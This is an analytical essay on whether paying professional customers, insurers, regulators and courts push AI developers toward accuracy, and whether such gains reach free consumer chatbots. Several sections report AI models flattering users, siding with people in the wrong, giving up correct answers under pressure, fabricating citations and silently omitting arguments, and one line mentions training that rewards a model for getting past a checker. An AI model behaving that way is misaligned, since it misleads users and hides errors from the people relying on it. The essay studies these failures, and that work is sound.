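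Suppose a vendor guarantees 95% accuracy and buys insurance that pays $1 million in any year when the tool falls short. If the insurer thinks there is a 10% chance of this, it expects to pay $100,000 a year and will charge at least that much. If the vendor improves the tool enough to cut that chance to 2%, the expected payment falls to $20,000. The improvement is worth about $80,000 a year to the vendor, even if no customer notices it. The argument that professional demand makes AI more truthful depends on incentives like this.

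But the vendor could save just as much by promising lower accuracy. A tool that is reliably right 80% of the time is cheap to insure against falling below 75%. The premium therefore reflects how reliably the tool meets its target, and the customer has to insist on a demanding one. Someone also has to measure the accuracy, which is fairly easy for fraud detection because the bank eventually learns which transactions were fraudulent. It is much harder for legal memos, where a misattribution that nobody noticed would count as a success.

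Insurers also offer cover for hallucinations. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, mainly using insurers' public statements. They found that some insurers, including the start-up Armilla and parts of the Lloyd's of London market, emphasise hallucination and general AI liability. But they counted a threat as covered if the insurer's marketing named it, and they expect a stricter test based on policy wording would find substantially less cover. Their results also don't show how often insurers pay claims.

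The Hindustan Times article says that insurers often set the terms of AI policies by running simulations to estimate how likely a tool is to make errors, which amounts to an audit. An insurer has more reason than a vendor to test carefully, because the insurer loses money if it underestimates the error rate. Buyers who can't afford to test tools themselves could benefit if the insurer publishes the results or the vendor passes on the saving.

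The insurance market is still too small to have much effect on the largest developers. Munich Re's cover for model errors goes up to $50 million, while insurers who specialise in AI put the biggest companies' potential liabilities in the tens of billions of dollars or more. Part of the problem is that so many customers depend on the same few models. Aon's Kevin Kalinich told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of claims at once from a fault in a widely used model. Leung and colleagues regard this as the one new problem in insuring AI. As a result, insurance is easier to get for a single vendor's tool than for the model underneath, where an improvement in accuracy would help the most people.

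Businesses seem to want insurance against AI risks. In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research group, more than 90% of businesses believed they needed it, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. The survey may overstate demand, because respondents did not have to buy anything and the group's members would like to sell the insurance. Insured businesses may also care less about errors, unless their premiums depend on how accurate their tools are.

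### Penalties for advertised accuracy

Regulators have acted against AI companies that exaggerated what their products could do. DoNotPay sold American consumers subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the company had never tested whether its product worked as well as a human lawyer. Under an order finalised in early 2025, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop claiming that the product performs like a lawyer unless it has evidence.

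Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records, sold to much more expert customers, including at least four Texas hospitals. It had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that its advertised figures were probably inaccurate and settled with the company in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed that if it advertised such figures again, it would either explain what they meant and how it had calculated them or have an outside auditor support them.

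A hospital could hardly have tested the claim on its own. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000, it would have had to review about 300,000 summaries without finding any severe hallucinations. By comparison, the doctors at the University of California, Davis thought that 2.5% of their AI-drafted notes, or 2,500 per 100,000, contained a hallucination that could do serious harm. They were grading a different product by a different definition, but the gap is so large that a buyer should have asked how Pieces got its number.

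The FTC brought a similar case in 2025 against Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text. The company advertised 98% accuracy, but the FTC cited tests in which the software was 53% accurate on general writing, only slightly better than guessing.

All three companies got into trouble for what they had said about their products. A vendor with the same error rate and more modest advertising would not have broken any promise. The easiest way to comply is to drop the claim, as several legal vendors did after the Stanford study. These cases still help buyers a little, because a vendor that publishes an error rate now has more reason to make sure it can defend that number.

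### Liability for a false statement

Courts have given developers less reason to worry about the false statements themselves. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued because ChatGPT had told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. One reason was that OpenAI warned users about errors. Another was that the journalist had not believed the statement and had soon established that it was false, so the journalist's checking helped protect OpenAI.

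Readers apparently did believe the AI in the case of Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota. Google's AI summaries falsely said that the state's attorney general was suing the company. According to AI Central, Wolf River is seeking more than $110 million and says it lost $25 million in sales in 2024 as customers cancelled contracts. If it wins a large sum, Google will have a strong reason to prevent such errors. Unlike a business customer, Wolf River never agreed to terms that limit what Google owes it. AI companies may also get less protection than social media companies did from Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, because AI companies contribute to the content, according to the Hindustan Times article.

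When a business gives its customers a chatbot, the business may have to pay for the chatbot's errors. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to compensate him. The tribunal didn't consider whether the company that built the chatbot should pay. Air Canada could have recovered the money from that company only if their contract allowed it.

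The law may therefore protect strangers better than it protects the professionals who buy AI tools. A law firm, for example, has signed away most of its claims against the developer and has a duty to catch the tool's errors itself. This complicates the argument that professional customers' spending disciplines developers.

### Whether customers leave

A customer who can't recover a loss can still stop paying, which may cost the vendor more than a lawsuit would. Suppose a law firm pays $2,400 a year for a tool and would have kept it for another five years. If the firm cancels after a bad error, the vendor loses $12,000 in revenue, while a successful claim under the contract would have cost at most $2,400. OpenEvidence is an extreme case because it limits its liability to $100, less than the roughly $130 a year it earns per registered doctor.

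How quickly a customer can leave depends on the contract. Anthropic's business customers can end the agreement at any time. OpenAI's customers may have committed to minimum spending, which they can't normally cancel. Thomson Reuters's agreements renew every year unless the customer gives 30 days' notice. Annual renewal delays the penalty for a bad answer, which makes it more tempting to cut quality.

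Buyers test AI products before they commit. Munich Re describes long trial deployments in which potential clients try to find out how well a tool performs, and it promotes its insured guarantees as a way to shorten these trials. Munich Re benefits from making the trials sound burdensome, but it would have little to sell if buyers simply assumed the tools were accurate.

It is harder to tell how much accuracy influences the final choice. In a poll of doctors by the physician network Sermo, 44% named accuracy and misinformation as their concern about clinical AI such as OpenEvidence, while 16% named legal risk. But doctors can have this concern and still use a tool, and OpenEvidence was growing quickly despite it. Supply Ontario's scoring of AI scribes is better evidence because it comes from an actual purchase. It gave accuracy just under 4% of the available points.

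Programmers change tools quickly, but they may switch for a faster agent, a lower price or a tool that can take on longer tasks as much as for more accurate code. Some of these reasons are hard to separate, because a coding agent that makes fewer mistakes can also work longer without help. A customer who pays for capability therefore gets some accuracy too, but might still accept a tool that hides its failures if it finishes more jobs.

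### Which routes carry a price

Insured guarantees give vendors the clearest signal, because a vendor with a less reliable model pays a higher premium for the same promise. But they cover few products and work best where accuracy is cheap to measure. Lost customers affect most vendors' income much more, but the signal is less clear because the vendor may not know whether a firm cancelled over a misattributed case, the price or a rival's new features.

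For now, legal liability passes little of the cost of an error to the company that made the tool. Standard contracts cap what a customer can recover and make the customer responsible for checking the output. Regulators' cases have mainly made it risky to advertise an error rate without evidence. A large award to a company like Wolf River could change that for false statements about people and companies that aren't customers. It would do less for a lawyer whose research tool misread a judgment, because the lawyer has already agreed to take responsibility for such errors.

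## Does accuracy bought by professionals reach consumer products?

If a law firm threatens to cancel its subscription over misattributed cases, the developer could retrain the model, which would reduce misattributions for everyone who uses it. Or it could change only the legal product, by writing stricter instructions, connecting it to a better case database, or adding software that checks each citation before the lawyer sees it. Any of these changes might satisfy the firm, but only retraining would do much for a tenant who asks a free chatbot about an eviction notice, and only if the chatbot runs on the retrained model.

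### How an improvement can spread

Training a leading model is expensive, so companies have a strong reason to use the same one in many products. WTOP News' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI shifts its focus to business users amid Anthropic pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, uses the same chatbot for dinner recipes and summaries of work emails. In April 2026, Friar said OpenAI had dropped consumer projects such as its video app, Sora, partly to leave enough computing power for a new model. OpenAI was aiming at "high-value professional work" and promised business customers more reliable output. If the ordinary chatbot runs on the same model, people asking for recipes also benefit from the reliability that businesses paid for.

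Post-training can also extend an improvement beyond the customers who asked for it. If a developer penalises invented cases because law firms complain, the model itself changes and may also invent fewer references for a student's essay. It is less clear whether it would stop inventing bus times too. By contrast, a confidence threshold that a vendor writes into a legal product's standing instructions affects only that product's users.

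Some features have moved from business products towards consumer ones. In January 2025 Anthropic released Citations, a feature for software developers that links statements in an answer to the passages that support them, and named Thomson Reuters among its early users. Two months later Anthropic added web search with citations to its own chatbot, at first for paying users. ChatGPT's search feature, by contrast, reached subscribers to the consumer plan Plus and the small-business plan Team in October 2024, before it reached large companies. Consumers evidently want search for their own reasons, so its presence in a chatbot is weak evidence that professionals' spending put it there.

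Public benchmarks give developers another reason to improve a general model. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* ranks models on work in fields such as finance and software. In early October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led its main index with 68.90%. Vals is also preparing a comparison of web search tools that will run the same model with each tool and score the answers on legal and finance tasks written by experts. A developer that builds a better model to top a benchmark may well put it into its consumer products, and the publicity may attract consumers who never look at the scores. But those consumers may get a different version of the model from the one that was tested.

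### How companies can keep products apart

Gemini 4 Argon cost $15.68 per test on the Vals index, and Claude Opus 5.5 cost $32.14. An ordinary question costs far less than these long professional tasks, but the prices show why a company might not give its most careful work to people who pay nothing. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that free users who reached their limit would get a smaller version, GPT-5 mini. A smaller model isn't necessarily less honest. GPT-5 mini, for example, abstained far more often than o4-mini on SimpleQA. But a smaller model can store fewer facts, so a company that wants it to be accurate has to make it search or abstain more.

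GPT-5 also came with a router, software that sends each question either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length before answering. Product decisions about routing can widen or narrow the use of a more accurate model that a company already has. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. That December OpenAI ended automatic routing for free users, who then got the fast model unless they chose the slower one.

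Companies can also tune a consumer product's tone separately, and this can affect its accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), which later appeared in Nature, researchers at Oxford trained models on answers rewritten in a warmer style. The rewriting instructions called for empathy, reassurance and an inclusive "we", while keeping "all factual details, technical accuracy, and core content without change". The warmer models still had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals, according to the preprint's abstract. They were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad.

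This partly supports Levitz's argument in Vox that it is hard to make a model more agreeable without spoiling it for commercial use. The warmer models got worse, but a company could sell the original to law firms and the warm copy to everyone else. Public benchmarks might not show the difference, because the warmer models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests.

Advertising is a more visible difference between the consumer and business products. The Russian-language report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) dates the first ads in ChatGPT to February 2026 and notes that Altman had previously called them an undesirable last resort. When OpenAI announced the ads, it said they would appear in the free version and the cheapest paid one but not in its business products, and that advertisers would not influence answers. Even if OpenAI keeps that promise, it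 earns more from advertising when people spend more time in the chatbot, whereas a law firm paying for a finished memo would rather spend less time on it.

Business revenue may help here without changing the model. In the same month, Anthropic said that Claude would stay free of advertising and that the company earned its money from business contracts and paid subscriptions. A company with enough income from businesses doesn't need to sell its consumers' attention. But OpenAI also had large business customers and still introduced advertising.

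### How much each group pays

Businesses provide most of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives the totals for the third quarter of 2026. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar Sees Cybersecurity As Potential 'Big Driver' Of Business* reports that Friar described OpenAI as roughly evenly split between consumers and enterprises, and Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* puts the enterprise share of Anthropic's revenue at roughly 80%. The last two rows of the table apply those shares to the quarter's revenue.

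| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | about $17 billion |
| Share from businesses | roughly half | roughly 80% |
| Business revenue, estimated | $5 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Other revenue, estimated | $5 billion | $3.4 billion |

On these figures, businesses supplied nearly 70% of the combined total. The companies count revenue differently. Anthropic includes everything customers pay through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of those sales. OpenAI's business share would probably look larger if it used Anthropic's method. Its president, Greg Brockman, has said that most of its revenue comes from businesses, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*.

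The trend in revenue favours the argument about professional customers. Friar told the Associated Press that businesses provided about 20% of OpenAI's revenue in 2024 and 40% by April 2026. Jin, in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, reports that the share is still growing and that OpenAI has cut prices to win more business customers. Anthropic has always depended on them more than OpenAI has. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic earned about $3.8 billion in 2025 from customers who pay by usage and $789 million from subscriptions. The company expects usage fees to provide "the substantial majority" of its revenue for the foreseeable future.

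Individual business customers also have far more influence than individual free users. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from just over 950 the year before. ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), leaving roughly 1.1 billion who pay nothing. In August OpenAI's advertising was on track to bring in $1 billion a year, a little under $1 for each free user. At that rate, a company would have to lose more than 100,000 free users to match the revenue lost with one $100,000 customer.

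If half of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumers, its 100 million subscribers each pay roughly $16 a month on average and together bring in about as much as all of its business customers. OpenAI therefore can't ignore what subscribers like, whether that is accuracy or something else.

Business customers also include many companies besides those employing lawyers and analysts who check what they read. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI released a product for investment banking and equity research, whose users have good reason to check its numbers. But it also released tools that let companies deploy AI agents to talk to prospective customers. A company that buys such an agent may care more about sales than about whether the agent describes the product fairly. The person reading the agent's claims is a consumer, so this part of business revenue could reward the inaccuracy that professional demand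 is supposed to discourage.

### What consumers reward

The best evidence on consumers' preferences concerns personal advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often 11 models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, endorsed what a user had done, and compared this with human answers. In the final version, published in *Science* in 2026, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

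Some of the test questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers picked 2,000 posts in which the vote went against the poster. On average, 51% of a model's answers to these posts said that the poster was not at fault. The vote doesn't prove who was wrong, and the voters had heard only one side, but a model whose answers side with half of the people the forum blamed gives them little outside opinion.

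The researchers then measured how people reacted. The Science version covers 2,405 participants. The preprint describes two of the experiments in detail:

- 804 people read an invented conflict together with an AI answer that either supported the person in the wrong or agreed with the human consensus;
- 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either flattering or not.

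In the live conversations, people who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of its answers about 9% higher, trusted it more, and were more inclined to use it again. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to curb flattery, and that training on users' approval may increase it.

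A 9% difference in rated quality is modest. Each participant used only one version of the chatbot, so the study doesn't show which they would have picked after trying both. They also said they intended to return, but people don't always do what they intend. Still, all the differences are in the same direction, and the participants had no sign that anything was wrong. Personal advice is close to a credence good because the user doesn't hear from the other person in the quarrel and may never learn that an apology would have saved the friendship.

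Professional customers are unlikely to stop a model from flattering consumers, even if both groups use the same one. A law firm checks whether a case supports a point, but has no reason to test whether the model sides too readily with a user who has quarrelled with a flatmate. Training a model not to misattribute claims might make it more willing to contradict people in general, but there is no guarantee of this. Professionals may enjoy flattery too. An analyst who likes being told that a forecast is brilliant may recommend renewing the subscription, and the firm will notice the flattery only if the forecasts start to lose money.

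Consumers both rewarded flattery and objected to it when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The update, released on 25 April, made the model markedly more sycophantic. Users posted examples of it praising absurd or dangerous plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The company explained that it had added a training reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, users who tried the new version in a comparison test had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

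The reversal was quick, so consumers have some power. But they used it only when the flattery had become ridiculous enough to share on social media. A smaller increase would probably have gone unchallenged, since the update did well in the comparison test. The affair also gives little support to the argument about professional customers, because the warning before release came from OpenAI's own testers and the pressure afterwards was mostly public embarrassment.

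Four months later, users complained for the opposite reason. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, many people missed the older model's warmth, and the company restored it for subscribers within days. It also made GPT-5 friendlier and reported that its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. The people who wanted GPT-4o back may have been a vocal minority. When OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in early 2026, it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, though by then only subscribers could choose it.

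### Would people leave a chatbot that says "I don't know"?

In September 2025, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield responded to Kalai and colleagues' proposal to reward models for abstaining. Xing argued that if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to even 30% of questions, users accustomed to confident answers would quickly abandon it. Measuring uncertainty also takes extra computing power, which Xing thought would be worth paying for in business operations where errors are expensive, but not in a consumer service that answers millions of questions a day. On this view, consumer products would keep guessing confidently even as businesses bought more careful AI.

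Kalai and colleagues later tested an answer-twice safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, and their results show what abstaining at Xing's 30% could look like. For every 100 questions, the safeguard removed about 10 right answers and about 19 wrong ones. A user should welcome that trade if a wrong answer does at least a little over half as much harm as a right one does good.

But users have to notice the harm. Everybody notices when a chatbot declines to answer. If people catch only one wrong answer in five, the safeguard will seem to users to prevent about four errors while withholding ten right answers. They will then prefer the guessing version unless a wrong answer is more than two and a half times as bad as a right one is good. Xing's prediction is therefore most plausible for people who check answers least, who would also benefit most from the safeguard.

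Xing may overstate the problem. The questions in that experiment were deliberately obscure, and someone who wants a recipe or an email rewritten would rarely see "I don't know". A chatbot that is unsure can also search the web, which costs money but gives the user an answer, or it can offer a best guess and state its doubts. A developer could test the prediction by giving a random group of users a model that abstains more and recording how many still use it after six months. A shorter test might mislead, since users may need months to learn that the cautious version is right more often when it does answer.

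### Legal help without a lawyer

Law is a natural comparison because people with and without lawyers need answers to similar questions. Self-represented litigants account for about 60% of the recorded American cases involving AI errors. Many people never reach court, and many low-income Americans have no alternative to a free chatbot. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) cites a 2022 study by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States. The study found that low-income Americans got no help or inadequate help with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems.

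In November 2026, Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures published a test of 23 AI models on legal problems. Legal-aid experts helped write 504 scenarios under the laws of six states, and the published results cover half of them. GPT-5 played the person looking for help. The models could search the web and ask questions before they answered, and another AI system scored the conversations against the experts' criteria.

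The models met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining the law, but only 30% to 50% of those for directing the person to a specific service, such as a local legal-aid office. Nearly all tended to offer national directories instead, which leave the person to work out which office covers their area. No model reached the 80% overall score that Vals set as the standard for a dependable first contact. The best, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, scored 76.37%.

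Lawyers have little need for the weaker skill. A law firm pays for an accurate account of the law but has no reason to ask where a tenant in Baton Rouge can get free advice. The results are therefore consistent with professional demand improving what professionals use. Another explanation is that training text contains many statutes and judgments but little about the opening hours and service areas of legal-aid offices, which change often.

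The ranking fits the argument about professional customers less well. On the Vals index of professional tasks in October, Qwen 3.8 Max scored only 48.27%, behind the best models of 12 other companies. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came second on that index, almost 19 points ahead of Qwen. Claude also came second on the legal-help test, with 74.94%, but the difference between it and Qwen on that test was within the margin of error. Two models can't establish a pattern, though they are enough to show that a lead on professional tasks need not carry over to helping people without lawyers.

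Even this test may overstate how well the models perform for ordinary users. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that legal benchmarks usually contain questions for which a lawyer has already selected the relevant facts and put them in order. A tenant facing eviction may tell a long story, mention the date of the notice somewhere in the middle, and leave out whether the landlord delivered it by hand. Language models use information less reliably when it is in the middle of a long text, and they often fill in missing facts with assumptions. The simulated clients in the Vals test were more like ordinary users than exam questions are, and the models could ask them for missing facts, but a client played by GPT-5 may still give a more orderly account than a frightened tenant would.

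Lou and Shin tested three small OpenAI models on 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a test based on law school exams. They then added typos to the questions or surrounded them with sentences about scenery. Accuracy generally fell, and the models' ranking changed. The sample was small and the models old, and Lou and Shin don't draw firm conclusions. Irrelevant scenery is easier to ignore than an irrelevant grievance against a landlord, so the experiment may understate the problem for real users.

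They also describe how progress for professionals could leave other people worse off. Research they cite found that training models to reason, which improves their scores on difficult questions, reduced their abstention by an average of 24%. A lawyer who supplies all the facts gets a better answer from such a model, but a tenant who omits an important fact may get a confident answer to the wrong question and is less able to notice the error.

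Free chatbots also lack the checking tools that make professional products safer. In tests by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, free ChatGPT models still invented citations, while GPT-5 with legal databases and web search caught every nonexistent case. A developer could run that check for free users too, but it would have to pay for database access and extra computing for people who each bring in about $1 a year. It will probably do this only when the check becomes very cheap or a court holds the developer liable.

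### Professional demand or better models?

Consumer chatbots have become much more accurate about the law, but professional customers may have had little to do with it. *Vals AI's latest benchmark finds legal and general AI now outperform lawyers* (LawNext, 2025) treats ChatGPT's near-tie with specialist legal tools in October 2025 as a success for both kinds of AI. The near-tie could mean that all the accuracy law firms had paid for had already reached ChatGPT, but it could equally mean that both kinds of AI had improved for other reasons. The test did not cover drafting pleadings, which people without a lawyer often have to do.

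OpenAI's revenue history doesn't settle the question either. Businesses' share of that revenue more than doubled between 2024 and 2026, and OpenAI's models became more accurate over the same period. But they also improved at mathematics and almost everything else, as did models from companies with very different customers.

Researchers could put the same questions to the free, subscriber and business versions of one company's chatbot to find out how much accuracy stays in the expensive products. They could also compare subjects where professionals check the answers with subjects where nobody pays for checking. For example, they could compare references to court judgments with references to local history, matched for how often each source appears in the training text. If invented judgments became rare much sooner than invented local history sources, demand from lawyers would be a plausible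 cause. A developer's own records would be better evidence, because they would show whether complaints from business customers led to changes in the shared model or only in the business product.

Abstention would be particularly useful to measure. A more capable model knows more answers, so its error rate can fall even if it still guesses whenever it doesn't know. Its rate of guessing on questions it can't answer is less likely to fall unless somebody rewards abstaining. If that rate fell first in business products and later in free ones, it would be good evidence that careful customers had changed what everybody gets.

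Businesses supply most of the money with which OpenAI and Anthropic train new models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) names computing power as Anthropic's biggest expense and businesses that pay by usage as the source of most of its revenue. Consumers therefore benefit, because professional customers help pay for models that know more and reason better. But the money would have this effect even if no business ever checked an answer. It pays for the accuracy that comes with a more capable model, and gives developers no particular reason to make a free chatbot admit ignorance or tell its users that they are in the wrong.

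## Does customer checking produce honesty, or only fewer errors that get caught?

A law firm that finds an invented case in its research can complain or cancel its subscription. If nobody at the firm notices an error, the developer loses nothing by leaving it in. Professional customers may therefore be paying to remove only the errors that people catch.

For the company that sells the tool, the average cost of an error is roughly

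*f* × *t* × *L*,

where *f* is the chance that someone finds the error, *t* is the chance that they trace it to the tool, and *L* is what the company then loses. Suppose *L* is $1,000. If people find 90% of fabricated citations and trace half of those to the tool, each one costs the company $450 on average. An AI-drafted brief may also concede a point that the client could have won. If people find only 5% of these concessions and blame the tool for one in five of those, each costs the company $10. The company then has far more reason to remove the fabricated citations, even if the concessions do more damage to clients.

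On this account, sellers have little reason to fix hidden errors and no reason to add them. Hidden errors would increase only for some other reason, such as training that rewards a model for getting past a checker.

The value of *f* also depends on whether anybody checks. A search exposes a fabricated reference in a minute, but *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) conservatively estimates that AI tools put 146,932 of them into papers in 2025. The estimate comes from an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, drawn from three sites that host papers before journal review and from PubMed Central, an archive mainly of published journal articles. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of the fabricated references.

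### What faded and what grew

In November 2026, Stanford researchers Queen and Zou published *The shelf life of LLM findings*, a broad test of which faults disappear. They took 50 widely cited findings about language models and repeated each experiment on 20 newer models, released by eight developers between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend line to the results and estimated how much of the original effect remained at the end of September 2026. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less was left.

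One of the 50 findings came from Walters and Wilder, who asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews in 2023 and found that 55% of the citations were fake. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, those two models rarely invented sources, but some other models still invented them.

| Result by September 2026 | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Fabricating citations; abandoning a correct answer when challenged; miscounting letters |
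| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Inventing package names; hallucinating about niche subjects |
| Persisted | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Giving praise that follows the user's preference; favouring a model's own text when judging; producing uneven "random" numbers |

Fabricated citations and praise fit the objection well. Readers can look up a citation, and lawyers have faced heavy penalties for not doing so. Users who are told their draft is excellent have no reason to complain, and in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred the flattering answers. Invented package names fit less well. They usually cause an error as soon as a programmer tries to install the package, yet models still invent them, though less often.

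The findings on sycophancy and deception fit worst with the idea that markets remove only the errors customers catch. If that were true, these findings should have lasted longer than most, but six of the eleven (55%) expired, compared with 41% of the other 39. The numbers are too small to show that these faults fade faster than others, but there is no sign that they fade more slowly.

Customers are also unlikely to have noticed one of the faults that have since disappeared, the tendency of models to abandon a correct answer when a user disputes it. The user usually believes the answer is wrong, so when the model gives in, it seems to have corrected a mistake. Researchers can measure this fault easily because they start with questions whose answers they know. In Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026), the computer scientist Mark Finlayson describes AI companies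 as producing models that "respond to observed problems". If he is right, a published experiment can prompt a fix that no customer asked for.

Publication can't explain every improvement either. UA.News reports that the habit of overcomplicating simple mathematics mostly disappeared about six weeks after researchers described it. A developer could hardly have read the paper, retrained a model and released it in that time, so the improvement was probably already under way. The average delay was about 16 months, which gives developers more time to respond deliberately.

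Models may still sometimes give in under pressure. University of Arizona News' *Study* reports that the seven models tested yield to misinformed arguments over a conversation. A test with only one challenge might miss this weakness, because a model could pass it and still give way after a fifth challenge.

Queen and Zou could retest only errors that someone had already measured and published. Their sample shows what happens to known errors, including some that ordinary customers can't see, but it can't show whether unmeasured errors are becoming more or less common.

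### Errors that look like ordinary legal writing

A citation search would miss some of the errors AI makes in legal work. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that a legal scholar who counts court cases with AI errors now warns of other risks from using AI in litigation. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, gives examples from a test of AI-written briefs by Harvey, which sells legal AI. Harvey found that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

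Hicks matches each kind of mistake with what can catch it. The table's last column adds whether the opposing party would have a reason to expose the mistake.

| Mistake | What catches it | Would the other side expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| A case that doesn't exist | A free citation search | Yes |
| A real case that doesn't support the point | A careful read of the case | Yes, if its lawyers read the case |
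| A case that a later court overturned | A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a case | Yes |
| A needless concession or a dropped argument | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | No, because the mistake helps it |

An opponent has good reason to expose a fabricated citation in a brief, but also to keep quiet about a good argument the brief leaves out. The client may then lose without learning why, and even the lawyer may blame a weak case. CoCoBench's categories cover citations, sources and reasoning, but don't obviously include arguments that the tool left out.

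Omissions also take a long time to find. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype built to help lawyers check AI summaries of depositions, which are records of witnesses' sworn testimony before trial. The nine sample transcripts averaged about 3,760 lines, or 150 pages at 25 lines a page. A lawyer can check one sentence of the summary by following its citation to the transcript. In one example, the summary mentioned a "life insurance policy" worth $10 million, but the cited testimony supported only the amount. A lawyer without such software has to read the whole transcript to find out what the summary left out. At two minutes a page, that takes five hours, so the summary saves no time.

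### A larger share is not a larger number

As fake cases become rarer, subtle errors will make up a larger share of the errors that remain, even if the tools also make fewer of them. Reports that subtler mistakes are replacing fabricated citations could therefore mean that the tools are getting worse, or that both kinds of error are declining but fabricated citations are declining faster.

A benchmark called HalluHard separates the two. Researchers in Switzerland and Germany asked models questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each followed by two more questions from a simulated user. They checked whether the cited source existed, and whether it supported what the model had said. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives the results for Claude Opus 4.5 on the research questions:

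| | Without web search | With web search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist | 38.6% | 7% | 82% |
| The source doesn't support the content | 83.9% | 29.5% | 65% |

Nonexistent sources and unsupported content both became much less common, but nonexistent sources, which are easier to check, fell further. If content with a nonexistent source always counts as unsupported, the rate of unsupported content with a real source fell from 45.3% to 22.5%, while its share of all unsupported content rose from 54% to 76%. A reader who looked only at the remaining errors would think this subtler kind was becoming more common, even though its rate had halved.

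This comparison covers one older model with and without a search tool, so it doesn't show what happened across the market. The court records can't settle the matter either, because the figures in Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) don't show how the share of fabricated citations changed over time.

The number of subtle errors does sometimes rise. The Czech outlet ČT24's *AI si o vědě vymýšlí jako bulvár, varuje studie* describes a study in which Uwe Peters and colleagues collected 4,900 summaries of scientific papers from ten models. Six of the models systematically exaggerated the results, often by changing the tense. For example, a treatment that "was effective in this study" might become one that "is effective". Newer models such as GPT-4o did worse than older ones, and asking for accuracy roughly doubled the rate of overgeneralisation. All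 these models are now out of date, and the trend may have reversed since. But the study shows that a model can become more capable and popular while a fault that readers rarely notice gets worse.

### When a better tool gets less checking

Reducing the number of errors in AI drafts can also increase the number that people end up relying on, because better tools give people less reason to check. In the earlier worked example, reading a judgment cost a lawyer $100, exposed four in five misattributions, and was worthwhile if more than 1 citation in 40 was misattributed. Suppose a tool misattributes 1 citation in 20. The lawyer reads every judgment, and 1 citation in 100 is still wrong in the filed brief. The vendor then improves the tool until it misattributes only 1 in 50. Reading is no longer worthwhile, so the lawyer stops, and 1 citation in 50 is now wrong in the filed brief.

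The tool makes 60% fewer errors, but twice as many reach the court because the lawyer no longer checks the citations. The lawyer is still better off. Each citation used to cost $100 to check and an average of $50 in missed errors, and now it costs an average of $100 in missed errors. The opponent and the judge have to deal with the extra mistakes but don't share the saving.

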